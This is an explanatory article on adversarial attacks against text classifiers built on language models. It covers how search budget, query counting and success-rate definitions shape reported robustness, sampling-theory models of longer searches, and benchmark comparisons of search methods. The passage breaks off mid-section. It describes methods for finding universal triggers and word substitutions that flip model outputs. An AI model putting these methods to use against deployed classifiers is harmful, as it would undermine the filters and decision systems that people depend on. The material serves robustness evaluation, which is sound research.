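# How Search Budget Affects the Success of Automated Trigger and Prompt Attacks on Text Classifiers

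## Attacks on text classifiers and how their cost is counted

A text classifier sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and small changes to a text can make them err where a human reader would not. A program can search for such changes by repeatedly altering the text, checking what the classifier returns, and keeping the alterations that help. Researchers call this an adversarial attack and the classifier under attack the victim model. They run such attacks mostly to measure how robust a classifier is. The robustness they report depends on the classifier, but also on how long and how well the program searched.

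### From text to class probabilities

A conventional classifier starts from a pretrained language model, a network that has learned to predict words from large amounts of text. Developers put a small output layer, the classification head, on top of it and train the whole on labelled examples. For an input $x$ the head computes one number per class, the logit $l_c$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

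$$P(c\mid x)=\frac{\exp(l_c)}{\sum_i \exp(l_i)}$$

With a logit of 2 for "positive" and 0 for "negative", the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability.

In a prompt-based classifier, a language model's word prediction replaces the classification head. The developer wraps the text in a template with a blank, the model predicts a word for the blank, and a list called the verbalizer maps words to classes. In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) give the example of a film review placed after the words "It was a ___ movie". If the model assigns "great" a higher probability than "terrible" for the blank, the review is classified as positive. Developers often still fine-tune the model a little; Xu and colleagues used 16 examples per class for most of their tasks.

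A chat model can also be asked to classify text, but *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) calls this an indirect route because a program has to extract the answer from generated text, and a usable probability is often missing. Typed decision models, which are only a few months old, don't rely on generated text. The developer supplies the content to judge, called the state, and one or more questions with defined answers, and the model returns a probability for every answer. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) dates the announcement of the first such model, TypeSafe's Jev, to 15 September 2026. *TypedBench* (2026) lists Jev's three question types: a choice among up to 255 named options, a score on a scale of 2 to 10 levels, and a yes-or-no probability called a noul. *Our Own Jev* (2026) explains that such a model needs only one run of the text through the network,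 called a forward pass, and that the probabilities come from its logits or from a small head on its internal states. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, compare eight decision models from six families, and *DICE* (2026) describes an OpenAI service similar to Jev.

The three designs look much alike to an attacker, since each maps a text to a list of probabilities. The important difference is that a conventional classifier performs only the task it was trained on, while a typed decision model performs whatever task the question defines. In *FlipJev*, Liu, Wang and Xiao (2026) therefore suspected that a text that misleads such a model on one task might mislead it on others, and they tested this on Jev.

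### Editing a text, adding a trigger, finding a universal trigger

A classifier might correctly label the invented review "The acting is superb and the story never drags" as positive, with a probability of 0.97.

An attacker can edit the review itself, for example by replacing "superb" with a synonym, until the classifier returns "negative". *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example in which swapping one adjective moved a sentiment classifier from 99% positive to 100% negative without changing the sentence's meaning.

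An attacker can also leave the review unchanged and add a few words, called a trigger, before or after it. A trigger found by searching on only one review may not work on others.

A universal trigger is a single sequence that the attacker hopes will flip most positive reviews, including reviews that played no part in the search. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the aim as a minimisation:

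$$\arg\min_{t}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathcal{L}(\tilde y, f(t;x))\right]$$

Here $t$ is the trigger, $x$ an input from the dataset, $f$ the victim, $\tilde y$ the class the attacker wants, and $\mathcal{L}$ a loss that is small when the victim gives $\tilde y$ a high probability. Averaging over inputs makes the trigger universal. In practice the search uses only a sample of inputs, so a fair test uses other texts. Wallace and colleagues searched on one part of their data and measured the trigger's effect on another. Adding their three-word trigger to the front of positive film-review sentences cut the victim's accuracy on those sentences from 86.2% to 29.1%.

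### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues break every attack of this type into four components, and most later work follows them. The goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, and a targeted attack succeeds only if it outputs a particular class. The transformation generates altered texts, for instance by swapping words for synonyms or characters for lookalikes. The constraints exclude alterations that change the text too much. The search method selects which alterations to try and which to build on.

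The transformation and the constraints together fix the search space, the set of all altered texts that the attack's rules allow. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, write it as

$$S(x)=\{T(x)\mid C_j(x,T(x))\ \text{for all } j\}$$

where $T$ is a transformation and each $C_j$ is a constraint that the altered text passes or fails. This set is usually far too large to try in full. A looser rule also admits more texts that fool the victim, so a success rate can rise with no improvement in the search.

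Constraints must also keep the true label the same, and this is where they tend to fail. If a trigger added the word "dreadful" to our review, a classifier might be right to change its label to "negative". Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their triggers for this reason, and Liu and colleagues barred any word that named the subject of the question. The latter rule works for a question like "Is this news text about sports?", because adding text that mentions no sport cannot stop a sports report from being one. It doesn't work for sentiment, since almost any added remark can affect the sentiment of a review, so Liu and colleagues left film reviews out of their totals. The film review is therefore one of the less reliable examples to draw conclusions from, although it is the easiest to explain.

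Limiting a trigger's length also makes an attack much weaker. In the positive-to-negative attack of Wallace and colleagues, a one-word trigger reduced accuracy to 46%, while a ten-word trigger reduced it to 13%.

The search is a loop in which the program proposes candidates, scores each using the victim's output, keeps the best and proposes new ones from those. Yoo and colleagues score an altered text by 1 minus the probability of the true class. When the attacker wants one particular class, a natural score is the margin, the probability of that class minus the highest probability of any other. A positive margin means the attack has succeeded, and a rise from −0.9 to −0.3 means the search is getting closer. In Liu and colleagues' version, each round makes 64 new triggers by small random edits to earlier ones and keeps the 16 best of old and new.

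How an attack program can score edits depends on its access to the victim classifier. A white-box attack has the victim's weights and can compute gradients, which estimate how the loss would change if one word replaced another. Wallace and colleagues used gradients to pick promising words from the whole vocabulary and then tested only those. A black-box attack has only the victim's outputs. *SEP-Attack* (2026) distinguishes the soft-label setting, where the victim returns its class probabilities, from the hard-label setting, where it returns only the chosen class. In *PivotAttack*, Liang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) call the hard-label setting the most restrictive. In the film review example, a hard-label attack can't distinguish an edit that lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.55 from an edit that does nothing, because the victim returns "positive" both times.

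### What counts as a success

The attack success rate is the share of the victim's initially correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Post-attack accuracy is the share of all inputs that the victim still classifies correctly, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

Suppose a classifier gets 800 of 1,000 reviews right, and an attack flips 400 of those 800. Post-attack accuracy is 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The attack success rate is 400 out of 800, or 50%. *SemRoDe* (2024) gives these two formulas and skips texts the classifier had already misclassified.

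Other papers use "success rate" for different quantities. The formula in *LimeAttack* (2023) divides all wrong answers after the attack by all inputs. Applied to the full 1,000 reviews, it gives 60%, because it includes the 200 reviews the classifier had already misclassified. An attack that changed nothing would score 20%. If the dataset holds only texts that the victim classified correctly, the formula agrees with the usual one. *TextDecepter* (2020) subtracts accuracy after the attack from accuracy before it, which gives 40 percentage points. The same attack on the same classifier can therefore have a "success rate" of 40, 50 or 60, and these figures differ more when the classifier's original accuracy is lower. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, counts only correctly classified samples in order to exclude the model's own errors.

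The restriction hides how accurate the classifier was before the attack. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, warn that a low success rate is misleading when that accuracy was poor, and they report both. On one film-review dataset, a synonym-swapping attack called TextFooler cut the accuracy of their undefended BERT classifier (BERT is a widely used pretrained language model) from 91.5% to 6.6%, which works out to a success rate of about 93%.

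For trigger attacks, the number of tries per input also matters, because several tries raise the success rate even without a search. Xu and colleagues searched for sets of triggers and counted an attack as successful if any trigger in the set changed the answer. On one sentiment dataset, a set of three random five-word triggers flipped 33% of the correct answers, compared with 58% for a set of three found by their search. Reporting only the 58% would overstate the effect of the search.

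### Queries, steps and computation

A query is one request to the victim model for its output on one text. A search step is one round of the loop, and it may take many queries. For example, a step that tests 64 candidate triggers on 10 documents each uses 640 queries. Plots of success against steps and against queries can therefore have horizontal axes that differ by a factor of 640 for the same search.

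Liu and colleagues state a budget of 2,000 for a search on one document and 5,000 for a universal search, but both numbers count candidates rather than queries. Each universal candidate needs a query on each of 10 documents, so the larger budget allows roughly 50,000 queries. That is about 25 times as many as the single-document search allows, although the stated budget is only 2.5 times as large. The count also depends on what is treated as one query, since each of their requests carries four questions about the same text and returns four answers.

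Computation is a third unit. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* describes a family of open decision models that runs from 0.6 billion to 27 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. A thousand queries to the largest take about 45 times as much arithmetic as a thousand queries to the smallest. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the network, which a plain query does not need. An attack that uses a language model to write its candidates has to run that model as well, which is why Liu and colleagues did without one. The software of Morris and colleagues saves computation by storing the victim's output for texts it has already scored, and this alone made one genetic algorithm five times as fast. Yoo and colleagues use the average number of queries as a stand-in for running time. That seems fair within a benchmark where every method attacks the same victims,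 but less so across papers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) reports queries and clock time separately.

The search budget is the limit on whichever unit the experimenter chose, and the choice varies a lot. Liang and colleagues compare attacks at 100 queries per text. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows its attack 200 queries when producing training examples and 2,000 when evaluating the finished classifier. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) sets no limit, to give its defence the hardest test. It notes that a lower limit would raise accuracy under attack and that no established protocol existed.

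All these limits apply to finding an adversarial text. Using a universal trigger afterwards takes almost no extra work, because the attacker pastes the same words into each new text without querying the victim classifier. If an attacker wants to flip 1,000 reviews, separate searches at 2,000 queries each take two million queries, while a universal search at 50,000 queries averages 50 per review. That average falls as the number of reviews grows, although the universal trigger may flip fewer reviews than separate searches would. Some searches don't query the victim either. Xu and colleagues found their triggers on a public pretrained model and then attacked classifiers fine-tuned from it, so a cap on queries to those classifiers would not have constrained the search.

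### A robust classifier or a short search?

If an attack limited to 500 queries per text changes the classifier's label on 10% of the reviews it tries, that rate alone doesn't show why the attack failed on the other 90%. Those reviews may have no adversarial version within the attack's rules, or they may have many that the search missed because it stopped too early or was poorly guided.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) built a case where the correct interpretation is known. They divided a film-review classifier's logits by a small constant before the softmax. This preserves the order of the classes, and so every decision, but pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1. For example, dividing the logits 2 and 0 from above by 0.1 raises the probability of "positive" from 0.88 to 0.999999998. An edit that lowers the first logit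 to 1.5 would reduce the original probability to 0.82, a clear signal, but would reduce the rescaled probability only to 0.9999997.

Against TextFooler, which uses these probabilities to guide its search, post-attack accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4%. Accuracy without an attack was 89.0% in both cases, so the attack's success rate fell from about 80% to 39%, even though none of the classifier's answers had changed. Raina and colleagues then rescaled the probabilities to realistic values, ran the search on that version, and tried the resulting texts on the overconfident one. Post-attack accuracy returned to 17.8%, which shows that the overconfidence had made adversarial texts harder to find but had not removed them.

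A common way to check an attack's reported success rate is to run the search for more iterations. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises researchers to plot success against iterations until the curve flattens, and to confirm that doubling the iterations doesn't raise the success rate. If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the reported rate is too low. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because a search guided by nearly constant scores can also level off early at a low rate, even when the classifier has many errors left to find.

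## What sampling theory predicts about longer searches

When a success curve levels off, the attack may have reached the highest success rate possible against that classifier, or the remaining adversarial texts may be rare. Probability theory can show what each case looks like for a simple attack that draws altered texts at random from the search space and tests each one on the classifier, without using earlier results to guide the search. Most real attacks do use earlier results, so this model is only a baseline.

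### Independent tries

Let $p$ be the probability that one random candidate flips the victim's answer on a given input. The candidate fails with probability $1-p$, and $N$ independent candidates all fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$S(N)=1-(1-p)^N$$

For $p=0.001$, this gives a success probability of 9.5% after 100 tries, 63% after 1,000 and 86% after 2,000. While $Np$ is small, the success probability is almost proportional to the budget. Later, each further thousand tries reduces the probability of failure to about 37% of its previous value.

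The formula explains why a defence can look more effective when the search budget is small. Suppose a defence cuts $p$ from 0.01 to 0.001 on every input. At 100 tries, the attack success rate falls from 63% to 9.5%, but at 10,000 tries it exceeds 99.9% with or without the defence. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a retriever, a model that scores how relevant a text is to a query. The attack was a beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best texts at each step. Adversarial training seemed to lower the success rate much more when the search kept 8 texts, tried 8 variants of each and ran for at most 128 steps than when it used 16, 16 and 512. The larger search could test 16 times as many variants.

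### Inputs that differ in difficulty

The formula holds for one input, but an attack success rate is an average over many. Suppose half the inputs have $p=0.01$ and the other half $p=0.0001$. Blind sampling then flips 32% of all inputs within 100 tries, 55% within 1,000 and 82% within 10,000. Using the average $p$ of 0.00505 in the formula would predict 99% at 1,000 tries. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula with the average $p$ gives an upper bound. The true rate falls below it whenever inputs differ in $p$ and the search makes more than one try.

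Success in this example also plateaus temporarily. It rises only from 52% to 55% between 500 and 1,000 tries, because the search has flipped nearly all the easy inputs and hardly any of the hard ones. All the inputs would eventually flip, but an experimenter who followed the usual advice and doubled the budget to check for convergence could easily conclude that about half of them are robust.

Real inputs are unlikely to fall into two neat groups. A common way to model a continuous spread is the Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1 with density

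$$f(p)=\frac{p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta-1}}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B(\alpha,\beta)$ is the constant that makes the total probability 1. A small $\alpha$ piles up inputs close to $p=0$. The share of inputs still unflipped after $N$ tries is the average of $(1-p)^N$ over this density:

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^N f(p)\,dp=\frac{1}{B(\alpha,\beta)}\int_0^1 p^{\alpha-1}(1-p)^{\beta+N-1}\,dp=\frac{B(\alpha,\beta+N)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

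The last step works because the second integral has the same form as the one that defines $B$, with $\beta+N$ in place of $\beta$. The identity $B(a,b)=\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, in which $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to non-integers, then gives

$$\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}\;\approx\;\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}\quad\text{for large }N$$

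So the chance of failure on a single input falls exponentially as the budget grows, but the average over inputs falls only as a power of the budget. Halving that average takes $2^{1/\alpha}$ times as many tries, which is twice as many for $\alpha=1$ and about ten times for $\alpha=0.3$. The table compares the cases so far, and three of its four rows have the same average $p$.

| Spread of $p$ across inputs | Average $p$ | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries |
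|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs at 0.001 | 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| Half at 0.01, half at 0.0001 | 0.00505 | 32% | 55% | 82% | >99.9% |
| Beta, $\alpha=1$, $\beta=999$ | 0.001 | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.3$, $\beta=299.7$ | 0.001 | 8% | 36% | 65% | 83% |

At 100 tries the three rows with equal averages are nearly indistinguishable. At 10,000 they range from 65% to almost 100%.

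*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) works out this mathematics for language models that attempt the same maths problem many times. A model succeeds if at least one of its solutions is correct, so the probabilities combine in the same way. On each of 128 problems, success approached 100% exponentially, but the average over problems followed a power law. The paper also shows that the power law doesn't require a Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent $b$ appears exactly when the density of $p$ near zero behaves like $p^{b-1}$, so the hardest inputs determine the tail regardless of the easy ones. For the Pythia family of open language models, the fitted exponents ranged from 0.19 for the smallest model to 0.37 for the largest. These exponents come from maths problems, and there is no particular reason to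 expect the same values for attacks on classifiers.

Since the hardest inputs matter most, short experiments extrapolate badly. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that the failure rate may be a sum of two power laws. In that case, a large term that falls quickly dominates at small budgets, and a line fitted there misses the small, slowly falling term that dominates at large budgets. They get better forecasts by fitting a Beta distribution to the number of successes and tries on each problem. They also spend most of the samples on problems where tries have rarely or never succeeded, because telling a $p$ of 0.25 from one of 0.75 does little to help predict success after thousands of tries.

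### Inputs that no allowed text can flip

In the Beta model, every input has a $p$ above zero, so the success rate approaches 100% as $N$ grows. A real classifier may have inputs for which the attack's rules permit no adversarial text. *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2022) defines a classifier as robust on an input when none of the texts that the permitted substitutions can produce is adversarial. For such an input, $p=0$, so $(1-p)^N=1$ for every $N$. Bay and Yearick prove that the overall success rate converges to $1-\pi_0$, where $\pi_0$ is the share of inputs with $p=0$. If the classifier is robust on 30% of inputs, the success rate cannot exceed 70% at any budget.

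The ceiling depends on both the classifier and the attack. Looser rules about which texts are permitted can raise it, and a program that never proposes some permitted texts can have a lower ceiling than the full search space would allow.

Estimating the ceiling by search is hard because a very small $p$ is difficult to tell from zero. A text with ten replaceable words and five options for each, including the original word, has $5^{10}$ versions, or about 9.8 million. If exactly one of them flips the label, 2,000 random tries have about a 0.02% chance of finding it.

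Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) point out in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* that a successful search proves a weakness, since anyone can check the text it produces, while a failed search shows only that none of the candidates it tried causes a flip. They also give the standard bound that after $n$ independent trials with no success, the success probability $p$ is at most $1-\delta^{1/n}$ with confidence $1-\delta$. They apply it to trials on different inputs, but the calculation is the same for repeated random tries on one input. After 2,000 failures, $p$ is below about 0.0015 with 95% confidence. This guarantee is weak because an input with $p$ just under 0.0015 would almost certainly flip within 20,000 tries.

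A failed search is evidence of robustness if its candidates cover the permitted texts densely enough. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari formalize this for paraphrases in a simplified local model, where each paraphrase is a point in a $q$-dimensional space and the classifier's score changes linearly across that space. If every permitted point has a tested candidate nearby and no candidate flips the answer, the classifier is robust under a slightly stricter limit on how far a paraphrase may drift from the original meaning. With a spacing of one-tenth of the permitted distance, each extra dimension multiplies the number of random candidates needed by about ten, so ten dimensions need on the order of ten billion. Many practical attacks sample from a fixed list of discrete paraphrases, which doesn't meet the conditions of the random-sampling result.

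### Why feedback helps, and how greedy search gets stuck

In the same simplified model, an attacker who knows the direction in which the classifier's score falls fastest only needs to try candidates along one line. Ten evenly spaced points come within a tenth of the worst case, however many dimensions the space has. This is the basic reason a guided search can far outperform independent sampling.

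Suppose that a trigger works only if it consists of three particular words in a particular order, from a vocabulary of 100. A random trigger succeeds with probability one in a million, so blind sampling needs a million queries on average. If each correct word measurably raises the probability the classifier reports for the attacker's target class, the attacker can settle one position at a time and needs at most 300 queries. But if the classifier returns only its chosen class, the attacker gets no feedback until all three words are right, and again needs about a million queries.

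*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and Teh, 2018) estimates how common a network's errors are with multi-level splitting, which uses intermediate scores to break a rare event into a chain of less rare ones. The method estimates how often random inputs reach a first score level, then how often variations on those inputs reach the next, and multiplies the results. If there are six levels and each is reached one time in ten from the one before, the estimated probability is one in a million, and finding it doesn't take millions of samples. If the method finds no error, that is only statistical evidence that none exists.

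Feedback can also lead a search away from the best combination of changes. A greedy search takes the single best change at each step and never reverses it. Suppose the attacker wants the classifier to output "negative", which starts at a probability of 0.05. Swapping word A or word B alone lowers the probability to 0.04, but swapping both raises it to 0.70. Swapping word C alone raises it to 0.20, so a greedy search takes C. If every further single swap then lowers the probability, the search stops at 0.20 without testing A and B together. Running it again from the same text gives the same result, so extra budget does not help.

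Greedy search does have a guarantee when changes don't reinforce each other in this way. An objective is submodular if a change never adds more after other changes than it would have added before them. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proves that the attack objective has this property for some neural text classifiers under simplifying assumptions. Greedy search then reaches at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible value. The attack can still fail, because the guarantee applies only to the score. If the best permitted text would give the wrong class a probability of 0.70, greedy search is guaranteed to reach only 0.44, which is below the 0.5 needed to flip a two-class decision. The property can also fail in practice, and *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial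 Textual Attack* (2021) gives a counterexample from a BERT classifier of film reviews.

A search can escape such traps by keeping several candidates, restarting, or making larger random changes. Liu and colleagues, for example, add one more edit per candidate after every ten rounds without improvement. Without such measures, a guided search may improve quickly and then stop below the ceiling. Blind sampling would eventually overtake it, but might need far more queries than is practical.

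### False successes on a noisy classifier

The victims considered so far always give the same text the same label. Some classifiers don't, so submitting the same text repeatedly can be enough to produce an error. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, note that a classifier which labels an input correctly with probability $r$ on each query does so $N$ times in a row with probability $r^N$. At $r=0.99$, the chance of at least one error in 100 submissions of the same text is 63%. They also tested an image classifier whose defence adds random noise, and against a persistent attacker it was less accurate than a version with the noise held fixed.

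A long search turns this noise into apparent discoveries. Liu and colleagues found that the probabilities Jev returned for identical requests about attacked emails varied with a standard deviation of 0.03 to 0.04. Take a candidate whose true probability for the wrong answer is 0.45, and assume normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.035. The threshold of 0.5 lies 1.43 standard deviations away, so a single query crosses it about 8% of the time. If a search tests 50 such candidates once each, the chance of at least one false flip is

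$$1-(1-0.077)^{50}\approx 0.98$$

Candidates further from the threshold are less likely to produce a false flip, but a long enough search will still probably find one. At a true probability of 0.40, a query crosses the threshold by chance about 0.2% of the time, so the chance of at least one false flip is 10% among 50 candidates and 88% among 1,000.

Guided searches are especially prone to reporting false flips because they gather candidates near the threshold and then select the highest reading. Among 50 candidates that all have a true probability of 0.45, the highest single reading averages about 0.53. The search then reports a flip with a seemingly safe score, but a new query will most likely fail to reproduce it. The chance of a false flip grows with every query, so the measured success rate can keep rising after the search has found every real flip, and can exceed the true maximum. New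 queries on the selected text expose most of these false flips, which is why Liu and colleagues repeat the query before they accept a flip.

Whether to count a text that only sometimes flips the classifier's label depends on what the experiment is meant to measure. An 8% chance per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can submit the same text many times, but in a benchmark that marks each text as flipped or not flipped, counting that text as flipped is an error. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) argues that a fixed set of adversarial examples loses its meaning for a randomised classifier, which may mislabel a text on one draw and label it correctly on the next.

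### What only experiments can supply

None of these formulas gives the actual distribution of $p$, and direct measurements are rare because they take so much computation. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) came close in *Single Word Change is All You Need*. They tried every word in a BERT classifier's vocabulary, about 30,000 words, at every position of the texts they sampled. This took 197 hours on one graphics processor for news articles and 115 hours for film reviews. On average, a single word tried at every position could flip 9% of the news texts and 16% of the reviews. The most effective 0.1% of words flipped up to 39% of the news texts and 49% of the reviews.

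These rates are far higher than the 0.001 in the examples above, but they aren't directly comparable. One "try" here takes as many queries as the text has words, about 43 for news and 32 for reviews. The count also includes replacements that change the meaning or make no sense, so a realistic constraint would lower it. The published distribution describes how words differ in power, so it can't supply the variation in difficulty across texts that the mixture formula requires.

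An experiment by Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari gives some evidence that sentences differ in how easily they flip. They generated paraphrases of 185 financial sentences, kept up to 40 for each (the median was 35), and tested random subsets on FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment. With 4 paraphrases per sentence, 11% of the sentences flipped. If all sentences were equally difficult, each paraphrase would have a chance $p\approx 0.029$ of causing a flip, and 52% of the sentences would flip with 25 paraphrases. Only 31% did, and using every paraphrase raised the figure only to 39%. Such a shortfall is expected if difficulty varies. But 35 paraphrases are far too few to show how many sentences have a very small $p$, because a sentence with $p=0.001$ would show no flip about 97% of the time.

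The gain from feedback is even harder to predict. Kazdan and colleagues state that their forecasts assume fresh draws with a fixed probability of success and exclude methods in which later attempts depend on earlier ones, so their curves don't apply to most of the attacks in this literature. In the combination-lock example, feedback reduced the search from a million queries to 300 if the score revealed partial progress, and otherwise didn't help. Measuring how much a real classifier's probabilities reveal requires running guided and blind searches on the same victim, over the same search space, with the same number of queries.

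## Benchmarks that fix the search space and vary the query limit

In 2020, Yoo and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of this kind. They took search methods from earlier attack papers, ran them against the same classifiers with the same permitted edits, and recorded how many texts each method had caused to be misclassified at query limits up to 20,000. Later groups reused parts of the design to test faster searches, and one group argued that the benchmark hardly requires a search.

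### Why the permitted edits have to stay the same

A paper that introduces a new search method often changes the transformation or the constraints too. Looser rules alone can raise the success rate, so the reader can't tell whether the search improved. Yoo and colleagues give two examples. The paper that introduced TextFooler compared it with an older genetic algorithm, but TextFooler rejected texts whose overall meaning had changed too much, while the genetic algorithm rejected texts that were improbable under a language model. Another paper dropped the constraints that preserve meaning and reported that a sampling method beat the same genetic algorithm.

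A simple count shows how much the rules matter. If a text has $W$ words and each has $T$ permitted substitutes, then each word has $T+1$ options, including staying as it is. Leaving out the original text, the number of altered texts is

$$(T+1)^W-1$$

A 20-word review with four substitutes per word has $5^{20}-1$ altered versions, or about 95 trillion. A stricter filter leaving two substitutes per word reduces this to about 3.5 billion. So a small change in a similarity threshold can remove more than 99.9% of the texts that might have caused the classifier to make a mistake.

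### Five search methods and what they cost

The methods in the benchmark all use the same score, change each word at most once, and stop as soon as the label flips. The query counts below are therefore roughly the most queries each method would make on a text whose label never flips.

**Greedy search** tests every permitted swap at every position, keeps the best one, and repeats this on the result. For the 20-word review, it takes 80 queries in the first round and 76 in the second, or 840 in total if it has to change every word.

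**Word-importance ranking** replaces these repeated passes with a single one. The program first estimates how much each word matters, for example by deleting it and querying the victim. In the invented review used earlier, deleting "superb" might lower the probability of "positive" from 0.97 to 0.60, while deleting "story" might barely change it. The program then goes down the ranked list, trying all substitutes for each word and keeping the best. This takes 20 queries for the ranking and at most 80 for the swaps. Other versions replace each word with a placeholder or use gradients to estimate importance. PWWS also takes into account the largest gain from any substitute for each word, so it must test all the substitutes before ranking the words. Yoo and colleagues added a random order as a control.

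The single pass uses fewer queries because it skips nearly all combinations. *Query-Efficient and Scalable Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Discrete Sequential Data* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for how many texts such a search can reach. For the 20-word review, the formula gives 81 texts, including the original, out of 95 trillion possible texts.

Beam search with a width of 8 tests all remaining swaps on each of the eight best texts from the previous round. It may therefore keep a swap that scores poorly alone and combine it with another.

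**The genetic algorithm** keeps a population of 60 texts for up to 20 rounds. It picks pairs of parents, favouring those with high scores, and builds each child by taking each word from one parent or the other. It then chooses a random word in the child and replaces it with the best substitute.

**Particle swarm optimization** also uses 60 texts and up to 20 rounds. For each text, it generates all the one-word changes and samples one. It also mixes each text with that text's best version so far and with the best text in the swarm. It uses by far the most queries of the five because it scores every one-word change for 60 texts in every round.

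The table applies the cost formulas of Yoo and colleagues to texts with four substitutes per word.

| Method | Queries grow with | 20 words | 40 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance ranking by deletion | $WT$ | 100 | 200 |
| Greedy search | $W^2T$ | 840 | 3,280 |
| Beam search, width 8 | $8W^2T$ | 6,160 | 25,120 |
| Genetic algorithm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | $1{,}200\,T$ | 4,800 | 4,800 |
| Particle swarm, 60 texts, 20 rounds | $1{,}200\,WT$ | 96,000 | 192,000 |

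### The 2020 benchmark

Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word. They sampled 1,000 Yelp business reviews, which are fairly long, and two sets of shorter texts. These were 500 single-sentence film reviews and 1,000 texts from SNLI, where the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another.

Of the three search spaces, one took substitutes from nearest neighbours in a word embedding, which places words with similar meanings close together. The other two used HowNet and WordNet, hand-built databases of word meanings. All three required the substitute to be the same part of speech as the original word and the altered text to pass a similarity test with a threshold of 0.9. The embedding-based space was the strictest because it also required a similarity of at least 0.9 between each substitute and the word it replaced.

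These are the results for BERT on Yelp with no query limit. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the average number of queries per successful attack.

| Method | Embedding | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking, random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
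| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

Greedy search's success rate rises from 39.5% to 93.2% when the substitutes come from HowNet instead of the embedding. Changing the search method within the same search space makes a much smaller difference. Even swapping words in random order succeeds more often in the HowNet space than particle swarm does in the embedding space, with about one-seventieth of the queries. Comparing only those two results would make random order look like the better search method.

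In the embedding column, beam search has a success rate 9 percentage points higher than deletion ranking but uses 29 times as many queries. Particle swarm adds another 4.5 points and uses almost four times as many queries as beam search. Over most of the benchmark, it used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search for an average gain of 1.2 points. The genetic algorithm did poorly. It used more queries than beam search in 11 of the 15 combinations of victim, dataset and search space, and had a higher success rate in only one.

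On Yelp reviews that every method flipped in the embedding space, beam search also changed a smaller share of the words (3.2%) than deletion ranking (6.9%) or particle swarm (6.6%). So some of the extra queries went into finding smaller edits, and success rate doesn't measure edit size.

How the methods compare depends on the query limit. At the smallest limits, random order does better than deletion ranking, which has to query once per word before it makes any swap. Deletion ranking soon overtakes it. Greedy and beam search choose each swap better but need a full pass over the text to do so, and on both review datasets they overtake the ranking methods later. Particle swarm lags behind over most of the range. It averaged more than 20,000 queries on Yelp in all three search spaces, so some of its successes came at query counts beyond the end of the plots.

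The crossing points also depend on the length of the text. On SNLI, where the texts are very short, greedy search in the embedding space needed an average of 7 queries and deletion ranking needed 22, because ranking the words took more queries than an entire greedy search. Yoo and colleagues therefore recommend beam search for inputs of a sentence or two and importance ranking for longer ones. If the number of queries doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or particle swarm.

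### Do simple heuristics suffice?

A year later, Berger, Riezler and colleagues argued in *Don't Search for a Search Method* (2021) that these comparisons reveal little about search. They had expected their new attack, which estimates gradients from queries, to beat the benchmark. When it barely did, they tried much cruder methods on the film reviews and SNLI.

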